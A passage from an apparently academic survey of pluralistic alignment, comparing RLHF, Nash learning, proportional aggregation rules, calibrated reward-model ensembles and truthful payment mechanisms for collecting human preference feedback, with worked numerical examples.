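The most serious objection is that if an honest majority of 51% prefers a to b, and there are no other responses, the maximal lottery always gives a. The drift penalty can give b some probability, but that probability depends on the developer's choice of β and need not match the minority's size. When the starting policy is evenly split and 60% of people prefer a, the equilibrium gives b 27% of the time at β = 0.1 and less than 0.01% of the time at β = 0.01.

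Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning fits diverse preferences better than RLHF. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle. Small changes in the size of each type change the equilibrium only slightly, whereas RLHF without a penalty jumps from one response to another. This is true within a cycle, but with two responses, Nash learning makes the same kind of jump when the majority switches from preferring one to preferring the other.

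Liu and colleagues take a similar view. They prove that, without a drift penalty or ties, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They describe this mixing as preserving minority preferences, but a minority benefits only if its favourite is part of the cycle of majority preferences. A response that loses to every other gets no probability, even if 49% of people rank it first. The method randomises when majorities contradict one another, regardless of how deeply a minority cares.

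Low distortion does not help either. Suppose 90% of people value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 10% value b at 1 and a at 0. Always giving a achieves the highest possible average utility, so its distortion is 1, but 10% of people get zero utility. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and leave fairness to later work.

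Majority rule is easier to defend for a single question than for a policy that answers millions of prompts. When only one response is possible, somebody has to lose, and choosing b in the 60/40 example would overrule 60% of people. Over millions of prompts, however, the same 60% may win every time. In elections, people who lose on one issue can often join the majority on another or bargain for something in return. Nash learning settles each prompt by its own majorities, without tracking who lost on earlier prompts, so a group of 40% that always votes together may never get its way. Proportional methods try to prevent this by giving each group influence according to its size.

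## Proportional methods: giving each group influence according to its size

A proportional policy would give the favourite response of a 40% minority about 40% of the time. This is easy if a developer knows everyone's favourite, but most datasets contain only pairwise comparisons and don't record who made them. Researchers have proposed getting proportional influence from such data either by estimating how many people could favour each response or by training several reward models whose rankings differ about as often as people's do.

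### Inferring group sizes from pooled comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as everyone who ranks the same response first for a given prompt. The groups can therefore change from prompt to prompt, and the method needs no demographic labels. It assumes that everyone has a strict ranking of the responses.

Let w(y) be the share of people who rank y first. These people choose y in every comparison that includes it, so the share who prefer y to any other response z is at least w(y). The worst result that y gets against any rival is therefore an upper limit on the size of its group:

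w(y) ≤ u(y), where u(y) = min over z of P(y, z)

The policy gives each response y a probability equal to this limit, u(y), divided by the sum of all the u's. The calculation below is for the population where 60% rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | u | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.4 | 40% |
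| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |

Without a drift penalty, standard RLHF would always give b and Nash learning would always give a.

The limits add up to 1 here, so they must equal the true group sizes. Usually they add up to more, and the data leave the sizes uncertain. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. The pooled comparisons would be the same if two thirds of people ranked the responses a, b, c and the rest ranked them c, b, a, even though b is the favourite of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

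Kim and colleagues' rule hedges between the two populations by giving each response probability in proportion to its limit. The limits for a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so a gets 50% and b and c get 25% each. In both populations, every group's favourite gets a probability of at least three quarters of the group's share of the population. In general, the guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate from the data. It averaged 34% in simulated populations with 20 responses.

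The worst case is when people split evenly on every pair of responses. With ten responses, each then gets 10%, although half of people might rank one of them first and the other half rank it last. The half who rank it first would get only a fifth of their proportional share. No method that relies on pooled comparisons can guarantee a larger fraction in every population.

Near-copies of a response also distort the result. In the 60/40 example, suppose the policy can word b in two ways, and people choose between the wordings at random. Each wording is still preferred to a by 40% of people, so each has a limit of 0.4. Together they receive 57% of the probability, and a falls to 43%. With ten wordings, a would fall to 13%. Developers would need to merge equivalent responses before applying the rule.

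### The four axioms

Kim and colleagues prove that their rule meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if some people move a response up their rankings and change nothing else, its probability doesn't fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers y to z, then y gets at least as much probability as z. (Under this rule z gets none.)
- Population-proportional alignment: every group's favourite gets at least some positive fraction of the group's share. The fraction can depend on the population.
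- Population-bounded manipulability: if one group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that rises with the group's size. Only a group containing everyone can reach 100%.

Borda, the rule behind RLHF, and maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, both fail the last two conditions, because a 51% majority can control the whole policy. Maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity. In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, if more people rank a above b, a becomes less likely to be chosen and c more likely.

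A random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen person, meets all four conditions and gives every group influence exactly in proportion to its size. But it requires data on people's favourites, which can't be inferred from pooled comparisons.

### What the bound on manipulation allows

A group can't raise its favourite's limit u by lying, because its members already choose that response every time. They can only lower the limits of its rivals. However they answer, each rival keeps a limit at least as large as the share of people who honestly rank it first, and these shares add up to 1 − w. The probability of the group's favourite therefore can't exceed

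u / (u + 1 − w), which is never more than (1 + w) / 2

The second expression depends only on the group's size, but it is loose. It lets a group of 20% reach 60%, and a group of 1% reach 50.5%. The first is often much tighter. If u is 0.3, a group of 20% can't get above 27%.

Groups can still gain by lying. In the population with three equal groups, the group that ranks the responses b, a, c can report b, c, a instead. This lowers a's limit from 2/3 to 1/3, and each response then gets a third of the probability. The probability of b, the group's favourite, rises from 25% to 33%, the maximum the bound allows. The probability of c, its last choice, rises by the same amount, so if the group values b at 1 and c at 0, it gains only if it values a at less than 1/2.

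The bound covers only a group's favourite. In the 60/40 example, neither group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. But if the 40% group misreports its ranking as c, b, a instead of b, c, a, the limit for c rises from 0 to 0.4. The policy then gives a 43% of the time, and b and c 29% each. That group gets its favourite less often, but also its last choice. If its members value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0, their expected utility rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

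A strategyproof rule would make both lies pointless. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can raise the probability of its favourite response by lying, but it allows gains below that limit and gains from other responses. It is stricter than strategyproofness in one respect, because it covers a whole group lying together rather than one person lying alone. Kim and colleagues also consider every group lying at once. If each group cares only about the probability of its favourite response, ranking that response first is still its best strategy, and a similar bound holds.

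Full strategyproofness was not possible. By Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, the only strategyproof methods that give no probability to unanimously rejected responses are random dictatorships, which can't be run on pooled comparisons.

### Trading proportionality against majority rule

A developer may still want to favour a response that beats every other head to head. No rule can always give such a Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group part of its share, since the first aim leaves the minority with nothing when there are two responses. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting s, which they write as β, that moves the policy between the two aims:

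probability of y is proportional to u(y) × e^(s × u(y))

At s = 0 this is the proportional rule. In the 60/40 example, a has a probability of 65% at s = 1 and 92% at s = 10. A Condorcet winner is the only response with a limit above one half, since all the others have limits below it, so the winner's probability approaches 100% as s grows.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons for each trial. People would prefer RLHF's choice to a random film 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the proportional rule. This measure favoured RLHF because a film's win rate against a random film is essentially its Borda score. RLHF and Nash learning both left some groups with no probability, but the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its group's share. Raising s moved the rule's win rate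 towards RLHF's and the guaranteed share towards zero.

When a single group misreported, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the new rule at s = 1.

Applying the rule to a language model is harder because a response has too many possible rivals to compare it with them all. Kim and colleagues train a selector that learns which rival is most likely to beat a given response. They use it to estimate u, then train the policy to match the resulting probabilities. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, with three simulated populations. In the first, 1,000 people ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of people preferred one kind of answer and 20% preferred another. The choice was between simple and expert answers in one population, and between friendly and unfriendly answers in the other. The last column of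 the table below gives the result for the group that received the smallest fraction of its share.

| Test | Training | Win rate against original model | Smallest fraction of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | s = 0 | 61.6% | 8.8% |
| Colours | s = 1 | 84.3% | 0.03% |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Expertise | s = 0 | 76.1% | 14.3% |
| Expertise | s = 1 | 76.4% | 12.7% |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 13.2% |
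| Style | s = 0 | 84.0% | 50.1% |
| Style | s = 1 | 85.3% | 36.4% |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 37.9% |

The colour test shows the expected trade-off, but the trained models are far less proportional than the theory predicts. With only two kinds of answer, the exact rule would be perfectly proportional, yet on expertise one group got about a seventh of its share, hardly more than under DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes GPT-4.1 made when sorting the answers into kinds. They describe the results as initial evidence.

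### Reward models that split as people do

Kim and colleagues' rule uses only people's favourites. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce disagreement on every pair of responses. They train a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these two numbers is at most ε on average, over prompts and pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy.

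In the 60/40 example, two reward models are enough. One ranks the responses a, b, c and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them b, c, a and has a weight of 0.4. Together they match all three pairs exactly.

One reward model per person would also match the population's preferences exactly, but that would be far too many models. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed to keep the average squared error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. A simple version of the argument is to draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the squared difference between p and the sample's share averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same limit holds when averaging over all pairs, so at least one sample of k people has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). The typical (root-mean-square)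 error is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 25 reward models and at most 5 with 100.

An average like this can hide the omission of a small group. Leaving out 5% of people changes the predicted split on any pair by at most 5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.0025 to the average squared error. A set can therefore be well calibrated and still include none of a small minority's views.

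The theorem guarantees that a good set exists, but no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of how people split on every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that adds reward models one at a time and readjusts all the weights after each addition. The first model learns to predict how annotators split, and each later one learns to predict the error that remains. The method doesn't require annotators' identities, but it does require several labels for each pair, not just the majority's choice.

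They trained sets of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Three had human labels, and the fourth used scores from other reward models. The benchmark was the lowest possible error for a single reward model that sides wholly with one response in each pair. On a pair where preferences split 60/40, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16. Sets of two to four reward models beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at about six. The reward models ranked responses differently from one another.

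The benchmark is fairly easy to meet. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model outputs a probability, so it can also predict a 60/40 split. But it can't provide separate, internally consistent points of view, which are the main reason to use several reward models.

Some of these points of view may be extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers without losing too much calibration. The guarantee is weak unless the set was very well calibrated to begin with. The criterion is also risky, because a minority that disagrees with most people about most things looks just like an outlier.

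### From a set of reward models to one policy

To use the set, a developer trains one policy for each reward model. For each request, the system picks one of these policies at random, with probability equal to its weight, and gives that policy's response. This is equivalent to a single policy whose probability for any response is the weighted average of the separate policies' probabilities. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing the user several responses, merging the responses into one statement, or letting the user choose a policy.

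Sampling gives proportional results only if the reward models rank the right responses first, and matching people's preferences on every pair doesn't ensure this. In the earlier example, three equal groups rank the responses a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Two reward models together match the split on every pair exactly: one with a weight of 2/3 that ranks the responses a, b, c, and one with a weight of 1/3 that ranks them c, b, a. If each model's policy always gives the response the model ranks first, sampling never produces b, although a third of people rank it first. Kim and colleagues' rule would give b a probability of 25%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of sampling, which only richer feedback, such as rankings, could remove.

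To check that their reward models would lead to different behaviour, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. They did not train any policies on the reward models.

### A jury of personal reward models

If a dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can model each person directly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does this with PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries judged chatbot responses. The method learns eight basic reward functions and represents each person by eight weights, much as multi-party RLHF represents parties by a few shared dimensions. A jury of these personal reward models ranks a list of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, new jurors are easy to add because only their eight weights have to be fitted.

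Freedman tested how much the result depends on the jury. One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. Ten jurors from PRISM answered yes. Ten simulated people from the 16th century answered no, and so did ten from the 20th. Language models trained on texts from each period played these people. A combined jury of all 30 also answered no. Two more questions, on husbands' authority over money and on punishing witchcraft, followed the same pattern, so the PRISM jurors lost every time despite making up a third of the combined jury. If a vote picks a single winner, a jury can represent everyone and still give a minority no influence over the result.

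The voting rule also mattered when the question about women's rights had ten longer answers to choose from. For the PRISM jury, an answer about the distinct natural roles of men and women won under instant runoff and Borda. An answer questioning whether the law should distinguish men from women at all won under Copeland, and a third answer won under plurality, which counts only first-place votes. For the combined jury, an answer that begins "Yes, but" won under all four rules, although the same jury had answered no when given only two options.

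The rules probably diverged because the jurors hardly agreed at all. The average correlation between two PRISM jurors' rankings was −0.09, close to the lowest possible average for ten jurors (−0.11) and below the zero expected from random rankings. Freedman presents the experiment as an illustration, and with ten jurors and one question, it can't show how often the choice of rule matters.

Every proportional method also needs annotators who resemble the people affected, because otherwise it is unfair to set a group's influence by its share of annotators. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) addresses this by training models on PRISM labels from a demographically representative panel of annotators. These models ranked above models trained on everyone's labels, but the test scored them against principles drawn from a representative group of Americans, which favours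 a panel chosen to represent the United States.

### When people get answers they reject

An objection to mixing is that it deliberately gives some people responses they reject. In the 60/40 example, the minority gets its last choice 60% of the time. The majority gets response b 40% of the time, although it could have had response a every time. Two people who ask the same question may also get contradictory answers.

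The usual reply is that this evens out over repeated use. Over 100 prompts on which the same two groups disagree, a proportional policy gives the 40% group its preferred answer about 40 times, while majority rule never does. This is a good reply when the prompts matter about equally, but it is much weaker for someone who asks one important medical question and happens to get the answer that most people consider wrong.

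Repetition also evens out people's influence, but it doesn't make them equally satisfied. Suppose people split 90/10 between two responses, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. Under a proportional policy, the majority is satisfied 90% of the time and the minority 10% of the time. Average utility is 0.82, compared with 0.9 if the policy always chooses the majority's response.

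Like a random dictatorship, Kim and colleagues' rule can give too little probability to a good compromise. Suppose half of people value response X at 1 and Y at 0, the other half value them the opposite way, and everyone values a compromise at 0.9. People then split evenly between the two responses in every pair, so the rule gives each of the three responses a third of the probability. Each person gets 0.63 on average, compared with 0.9 if the compromise were always chosen.

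Repetition also doesn't help people who care what the system tells others. If a policy encourages a dangerous diet in 5% of its answers, the harm grows as more people use it.

Halpern and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think sampling is most valuable for creative work and recommendations, where variety is useful in itself. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer, or a refusal if necessary, is often safer, although an answer that seems neutral can still favour one side through its framing.

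## Paying annotators to report truthfully

All the methods so far leave people some reason to misreport their preferences. For instance, the proportional rule limits what a group can gain by lying but does not eliminate it. But Gibbard's theorems assume that people care only about the outcome. If they also care about money, a developer can charge them for influencing the outcome and set the charges so that lying costs them more than they gain from it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting feedback as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants.

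### Charging people for their effect on others

The standard tool is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which grew out of papers by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports how much each outcome is worth to them in money. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays

charge = (highest total the others could have without this participant) − (the others' total under the chosen outcome)

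The charge equals the loss that the participant's report causes everyone else.

Suppose three groups must share a policy that gives either response A or response B.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

B wins if every group reports honestly. Without charges, group 1 could gain 4 by claiming that A is worth 10 to it, because A would then win by 11 to 6. With charges, group 1 would have to pay 5 for that switch, because the other two groups' total value would fall from 6 under B to 1 under A. The lie would therefore leave it 1 worse off. If group 1 reports honestly, it pays nothing, because B wins with or without its report.

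Under honest reports, group 2 pays 5 and keeps a gain of 1. It pays 5 because groups 1 and 3 would have a total of 5 under A without it, and they have nothing under B. Group 2 can't reduce its payment by understating the value of B, because the payment depends only on the outcome and the other groups' reports. A lower claim either changes nothing or stops B from being chosen.

In general, a participant's value minus their charge equals the sum of their own value and the others' reported values under the chosen outcome, minus an amount that the participant's report cannot affect. The mechanism maximises that sum if the participant reports honestly, so no other report can leave them better off.

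Under VCG, adding a constant to all of one group's values doesn't change the winner or any charge. VCG therefore avoids the zero-point problem that affects max-min and Nash welfare, but it still requires the groups' values to be in a common unit.

### Several groups buying one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to RLHF. They imagine departments of a company, or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a single model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider then trains the policy that maximises

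sum over groups of (reported size × average reward) − penalty for drifting from the starting policy

Rewards can't be negative, and every group's rewards are scaled the same way, so that either the highest is 1 or the sum over all responses is 1. A group therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its rewards by ten.

A group can still lie in other ways. Suppose it values at least two responses differently and gives no response a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, this group can get a better policy by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the others report. If its lowest reward is already zero, Sun and colleagues give a condition under which a lie that helps the group exists, and argue that the condition is very likely to hold. Both results assume that the trained policy gives every response some probability, which a KL penalty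 ensures.

To set a group's charge, the provider also trains a policy without that group. It scores both policies by the other groups' welfare minus the drift penalty, and the group pays the difference. For example, take two groups with one member each, a starting policy that gives A and B equally often, and a KL penalty with β = 0.5. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1.

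| Group 1's reported reward for B | Probability of A | Group 1's true average reward | Charge | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 27% | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 0 (false) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The lie raises group 1's reward by 0.12 and its charge by 0.18.

Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule, every group's best strategy is to report both its size and its rewards truthfully. Charges are never negative, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. For the KL penalty and some others, any other charges that make honesty optimal differ from these only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

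The rule requires an objective that is a sum over groups. It doesn't work for Nash welfare or the MaxMin-RLHF objective, so a provider that wants to favour the worst-off group can't simply add these charges.

Training also introduces errors, so the provider's reward model will differ somewhat from the one a group reports. If the difference is at most ε for every response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. Sun and colleagues expect groups to stay honest when working out the best lie would take more effort than that gain is worth. But the bound is loose when the stakes are small. Errors of 0.05 allow a gain of up to 0.1 per member, which is more than the 0.06 lost by the lie in the table, so the theorem would no longer rule out that lie.

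Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because each group requires an additional training run. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use intermediate models saved during the main run, but these depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Or the provider can stop the additional runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative charges, meaning the provider owes the group money.

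Their experiments used Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless replies and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups disagreed about what makes a good summary. The researchers trained a model on each group's reward, blended the two models in different proportions, and chose the best blend for the reported preferences. One group either exaggerated its size or shifted its reported rewards away from the other group's. Both lies produced a model that the lying group liked better, but its charge rose by more than its gain in every case. The gain from lying is the more informative result, because it shows that crude lies can work on a real language model. The result about charges follows from the theorem, since the researchers picked the best blend from a fixed list.

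### Reporting probabilities instead of choices

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, change what annotators report. Instead of choosing an answer, each annotator gives every answer a probability, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. The developer combines the reports into a score for each answer,

score of a = (sum over annotators of P_i(a)^α)^(1/α)

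and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. It then draws training labels at these rates and trains the policy with DPO.

The parameter α selects the rule, with α = 1 giving the ordinary average and α = 0 giving the geometric mean. As α falls towards minus infinity, each answer's score approaches the lowest probability that anyone gave it. Park and colleagues connect this family to welfare functions. If the probabilities come from rewards through an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several answers, the geometric mean corresponds to averaging rewards, and the lowest-probability rule corresponds to max-min.

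One annotator can easily manipulate the lowest-probability rule, no matter how many others disagree. In one example, one annotator gives A 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest probabilities are 20% for A and 40% for B, so A gets one third after rescaling. If the lone annotator instead reports 87% for A and 13% for B, the lowest probability for B drops to 13% and A gets the 60% that annotator wanted.

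To prevent it, Park and colleagues assume that each annotator wants the combined probabilities to be close to their own:

utility = −(distance between the annotator's view and the result) − charge

The developer picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each annotator pays the others' total distance from this result, minus the smallest total distance the others could have without that annotator. This is VCG with closeness in place of value, so honesty is again the best strategy whatever the others do. Park and colleagues also find, for each rule in their family, a distance whose total that rule minimises, so a developer can choose α first and derive the charges from it. This is easy to compute, unlike VCG in general.

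For the ordinary average, the matching distance is the KL divergence. Suppose one annotator gives A 60% and another gives it 20%. If both report honestly, the average is 40%, and the first annotator loses 0.08 from distance and 0.09 from the charge, or 0.17 in total. By reporting 100% instead, they could move the average to 60% and reduce the distance to zero, but the charge would rise to 0.33.

The scheme depends on the assumed utility. Someone who gives A 60% may think that A is probably the better answer and want the policy to give A every time. That person would prefer a result of 100% to one of 60%, and could still gain by exaggerating. The scheme also assumes that every annotator would pay the same amount to bring the result one unit closer to their own view.

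### Auctioning influence over a reply

In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) design MOSAIC, an auction for firms that want a chatbot to mention their products. For each user's question, a language model writes a list of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a reward for each reply. The platform then picks a reply at random, with probabilities that approach those of the optimal RLHF policy as the list grows. Here, the starting policy is the ordinary chatbot (the reference model), and the advertisers' total reward replaces the annotators'.

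Ordinary VCG is impractical here because it requires finding the best of all possible replies, which is too hard to compute. If the platform uses an approximation, honesty may no longer be the best strategy. MOSAIC instead uses a payment formula derived from Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 work that makes honesty optimal no matter how few candidate replies are considered. In 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum, provided that the model writing them was told who the advertisers were.

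A firm that stays out of an ordinary auction loses nothing, but a chatbot's reply can hurt a firm that didn't bid. Suppose that β = 1 and that, without a firm's bid, it would lose 2 from half of the replies and nothing from the rest. If the firm stays out, it loses 1 on average. If it takes part, the probability of a harmful reply falls to 12%, so it loses 0.24 on average from the replies and pays 0.33, a total of 0.57. Taking part is better than staying out, but the firm is still worse off than if the chatbot had never mentioned its business. Soumalias and colleagues argue that no mechanism can rule this out while keeping advertisers honest and reaching the optimum. They guarantee only that an advertiser does not lose on average if none of the candidate replies would harm it.

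### Paying with influence instead of money

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments require complicated billing. They propose rewarding honest annotators with more influence. Annotators report the probability that one response is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the system learns which response really was better and updates each weight:

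new weight = old weight × (1 − s × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and s sets the speed of adjustment.

Scoring reports by squared error makes honesty optimal. Someone who believes that the first response is better with probability 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.40 if they report 100%. Other ways to reward accuracy can encourage exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a report gets a weight of 1 if it falls within 0.2 of the outcome, ½ if it falls within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same person would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80% or more.

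The proof assumes that people want a large weight. But a person's influence depends on their share of the total weight, and reporting honestly only approximately maximizes that share.

Hao and Duan also prove that the system gradually learns to rely on the most accurate annotator. Over T rounds with N annotators, its total squared error exceeds that annotator's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With 100 annotators and 100 rounds, this allows an excess of 0.46 per round, which is a weak guarantee, since always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. The excess falls to 0.05 after 10,000 rounds, but that would take about 190 years with the weekly rounds Hao and Duan suggest. Simulation results were better than the bound suggests. With five annotators, the weights came to reflect accuracy within 100 rounds.

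A more basic limit is that the method requires a right answer to check reports against. The 2026 paper focuses on questions that have one, such as whether a road is congested, which roadside sensors can confirm later. The 2024 paper takes customers' experience as the truth. When people disagree about values, doing so makes majority taste the standard of accuracy.

Suppose two annotators always prefer opposite responses and report their own preferences with certainty. Customers agree with the first annotator 70% of the time. With s = 0.1 and one comparison per round, the second annotator's expected weight after 100 rounds is 1.5% of the first's. Annotators with minority tastes can keep their influence only by predicting what the majority will like. Hao and Duan also mention peer prediction, a line of work for cases where the truth is unknown.

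### Charging people whom companies normally pay

Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that large AI companies employ full-time annotators. Few people would do this work if they were charged for it. This objection has less force against Sun and colleagues, whose participants are customers buying a model. Park and colleagues address it by suggesting that a government agency could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays each annotator.

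The second suggestion fits the mathematics because a payment that does not depend on an annotator's report leaves their incentives unchanged. A company can therefore offer a fixed fee and deduct the VCG charge from it. In the three-group example, a fee of 5 per group would cover every charge when all the groups are honest. The company would pay out 15 in fees and get 5 back in charges. In a large pool, one annotator's report seldom changes the outcome, so most charges would be close to zero. The gains from lying would be equally small, and a company might reasonably decide that the accounting isn't worth the trouble.

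None of these payment rules appears to have been tested with human annotators. Recent research on annotators' pay looks at rewarding careful work instead of charging for influence. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for annotators who pass a statistical check on a sample of their labels. The check uses questions that look like the ordinary ones but have answers the company is nearly certain about. In experiments, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than a standard test of whether people are reading the instructions.

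In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that comparing annotators with an expert works badly when tastes differ, and propose checking each annotator's answers for consistency. Both checks can catch carelessness, but a strategic annotator could pass them by answering the obvious questions honestly and lying consistently about the contested ones.

### What money measures

All the VCG-style schemes assume that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If it isn't, honesty may no longer be the best strategy. In the two-group example, group 1 gains 0.12 units of reward by lying and is charged an extra 0.18 units of money. The lie becomes profitable if group 1 values a unit of reward at more than about 1.5 units of money, which a rich group may well do.

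The total that VCG maximises also depends on what people are willing to pay. Suppose group 2 in the first example cares most about the choice but is poor and can offer only 3 for response B. Response A then wins by 5 to 3. Sun and colleagues' common scale for rewards stops a rich group from bidding higher. But the group can still claim to have more members than it has, and the resulting charge won't deter it if it can easily afford it.

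Soumalias and colleagues recommend their auction only where charging people is reasonable. This seems fair enough in advertising, although the chatbot's users cannot bid, and the platform protects them only by limiting how far replies can differ from the reference model's. On a political question, the same auction would let people buy influence over what everyone is told. Hao and Duan's weights are better in this respect because nobody can buy them directly.

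### Collusion and false identities

The VCG guarantee covers one participant who changes their report while the others' reports stay fixed, but not participants who coordinate. In the three-group example, groups 1 and 3 both prefer A. If each claims that A is worth 10, A wins by 20 to 6. Neither group pays, because A would still have won by 10 to 6 without that group's report. Group 1 gains 4, group 3 gains 1, and the total value falls from 6 to 5. Neither group can do better by backing out, so they don't have to trust each other much.

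Even without an ally, group 1 can avoid paying for a lie by registering under two names and claiming under each that A is worth 6. Together with group 3's honest report of 1, either claim is enough for A to beat B by 7 to 6. Neither name changes the outcome on its own, so group 1 pays nothing. Under one name, it would have paid 5 for the same lie.

Payments therefore protect a developer only if it knows who the participants are and can be fairly sure they act separately. A provider that signs contracts with a few hospitals can check this. A chatbot company that collects ratings from anonymous accounts would find it much harder, since one person can open many accounts.

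False identities can also undermine Hao and Duan's weights. These weights only fall, so if new accounts started at 1, an annotator with a poor record could regain full influence by registering again. Starting newcomers at a lower weight would discourage this but also reduce honest newcomers' influence. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established annotator, but with s = 0.1, a newcomer whose average squared error is lower by 0.1 may need 231 rounds to overtake an annotator with ten times the weight.

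## The median rule: learning a policy that one annotator cannot steer

Charging people for their influence is one way to make lying unprofitable. Another is to combine their reports so that exaggeration has no effect, which requires no money. On a rating scale the median has this property, because an extreme report moves it no further than a moderate one on the same side. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed how one liar can steer policies trained for utilitarian or max-min welfare, extend the idea to whole policies. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response and trains the policy on the median values. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the values that make a person's answers most probable.)

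### Lying by answering as someone else

Each of k annotators answers n comparisons that the developer fixed in advance. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's d known features, as in multi-party RLHF. As before, an annotator who lies answers every comparison as someone with different weights would.

Suppose an annotator gives a feature a weight of −1, and two responses differ only by one unit of that feature. An honest annotator picks the response with less of the feature 73% of the time. To claim a weight of −4, the annotator has to pick that response 98% of the time. Exaggerating therefore means answering more consistently, and someone who always picks the response they like better counts as exaggerating even if they mean no harm.

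*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes the difference between RLHF and a strategyproof rule to these choice probabilities. In the setting it studies, if annotators always choose decisively and can lie only about which response they prefer, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. The gap shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive.

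Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let annotators revise single answers afterwards, because an annotator who changes one may only be correcting a slip. The developer aims to maximise the annotators' average utility, assuming they are representative of the population.

### Why strategyproof methods can waste most of the welfare

Without further assumptions, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for some group of k annotators. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It uses one prompt and gives each possible response its own feature, so that an annotator's weights are their utilities for the responses. It then converts each voter's ranking into utilities, with 1 for the favourite, just under 1 for the second choice, and almost 0 for the others, decreasing in ranked order.

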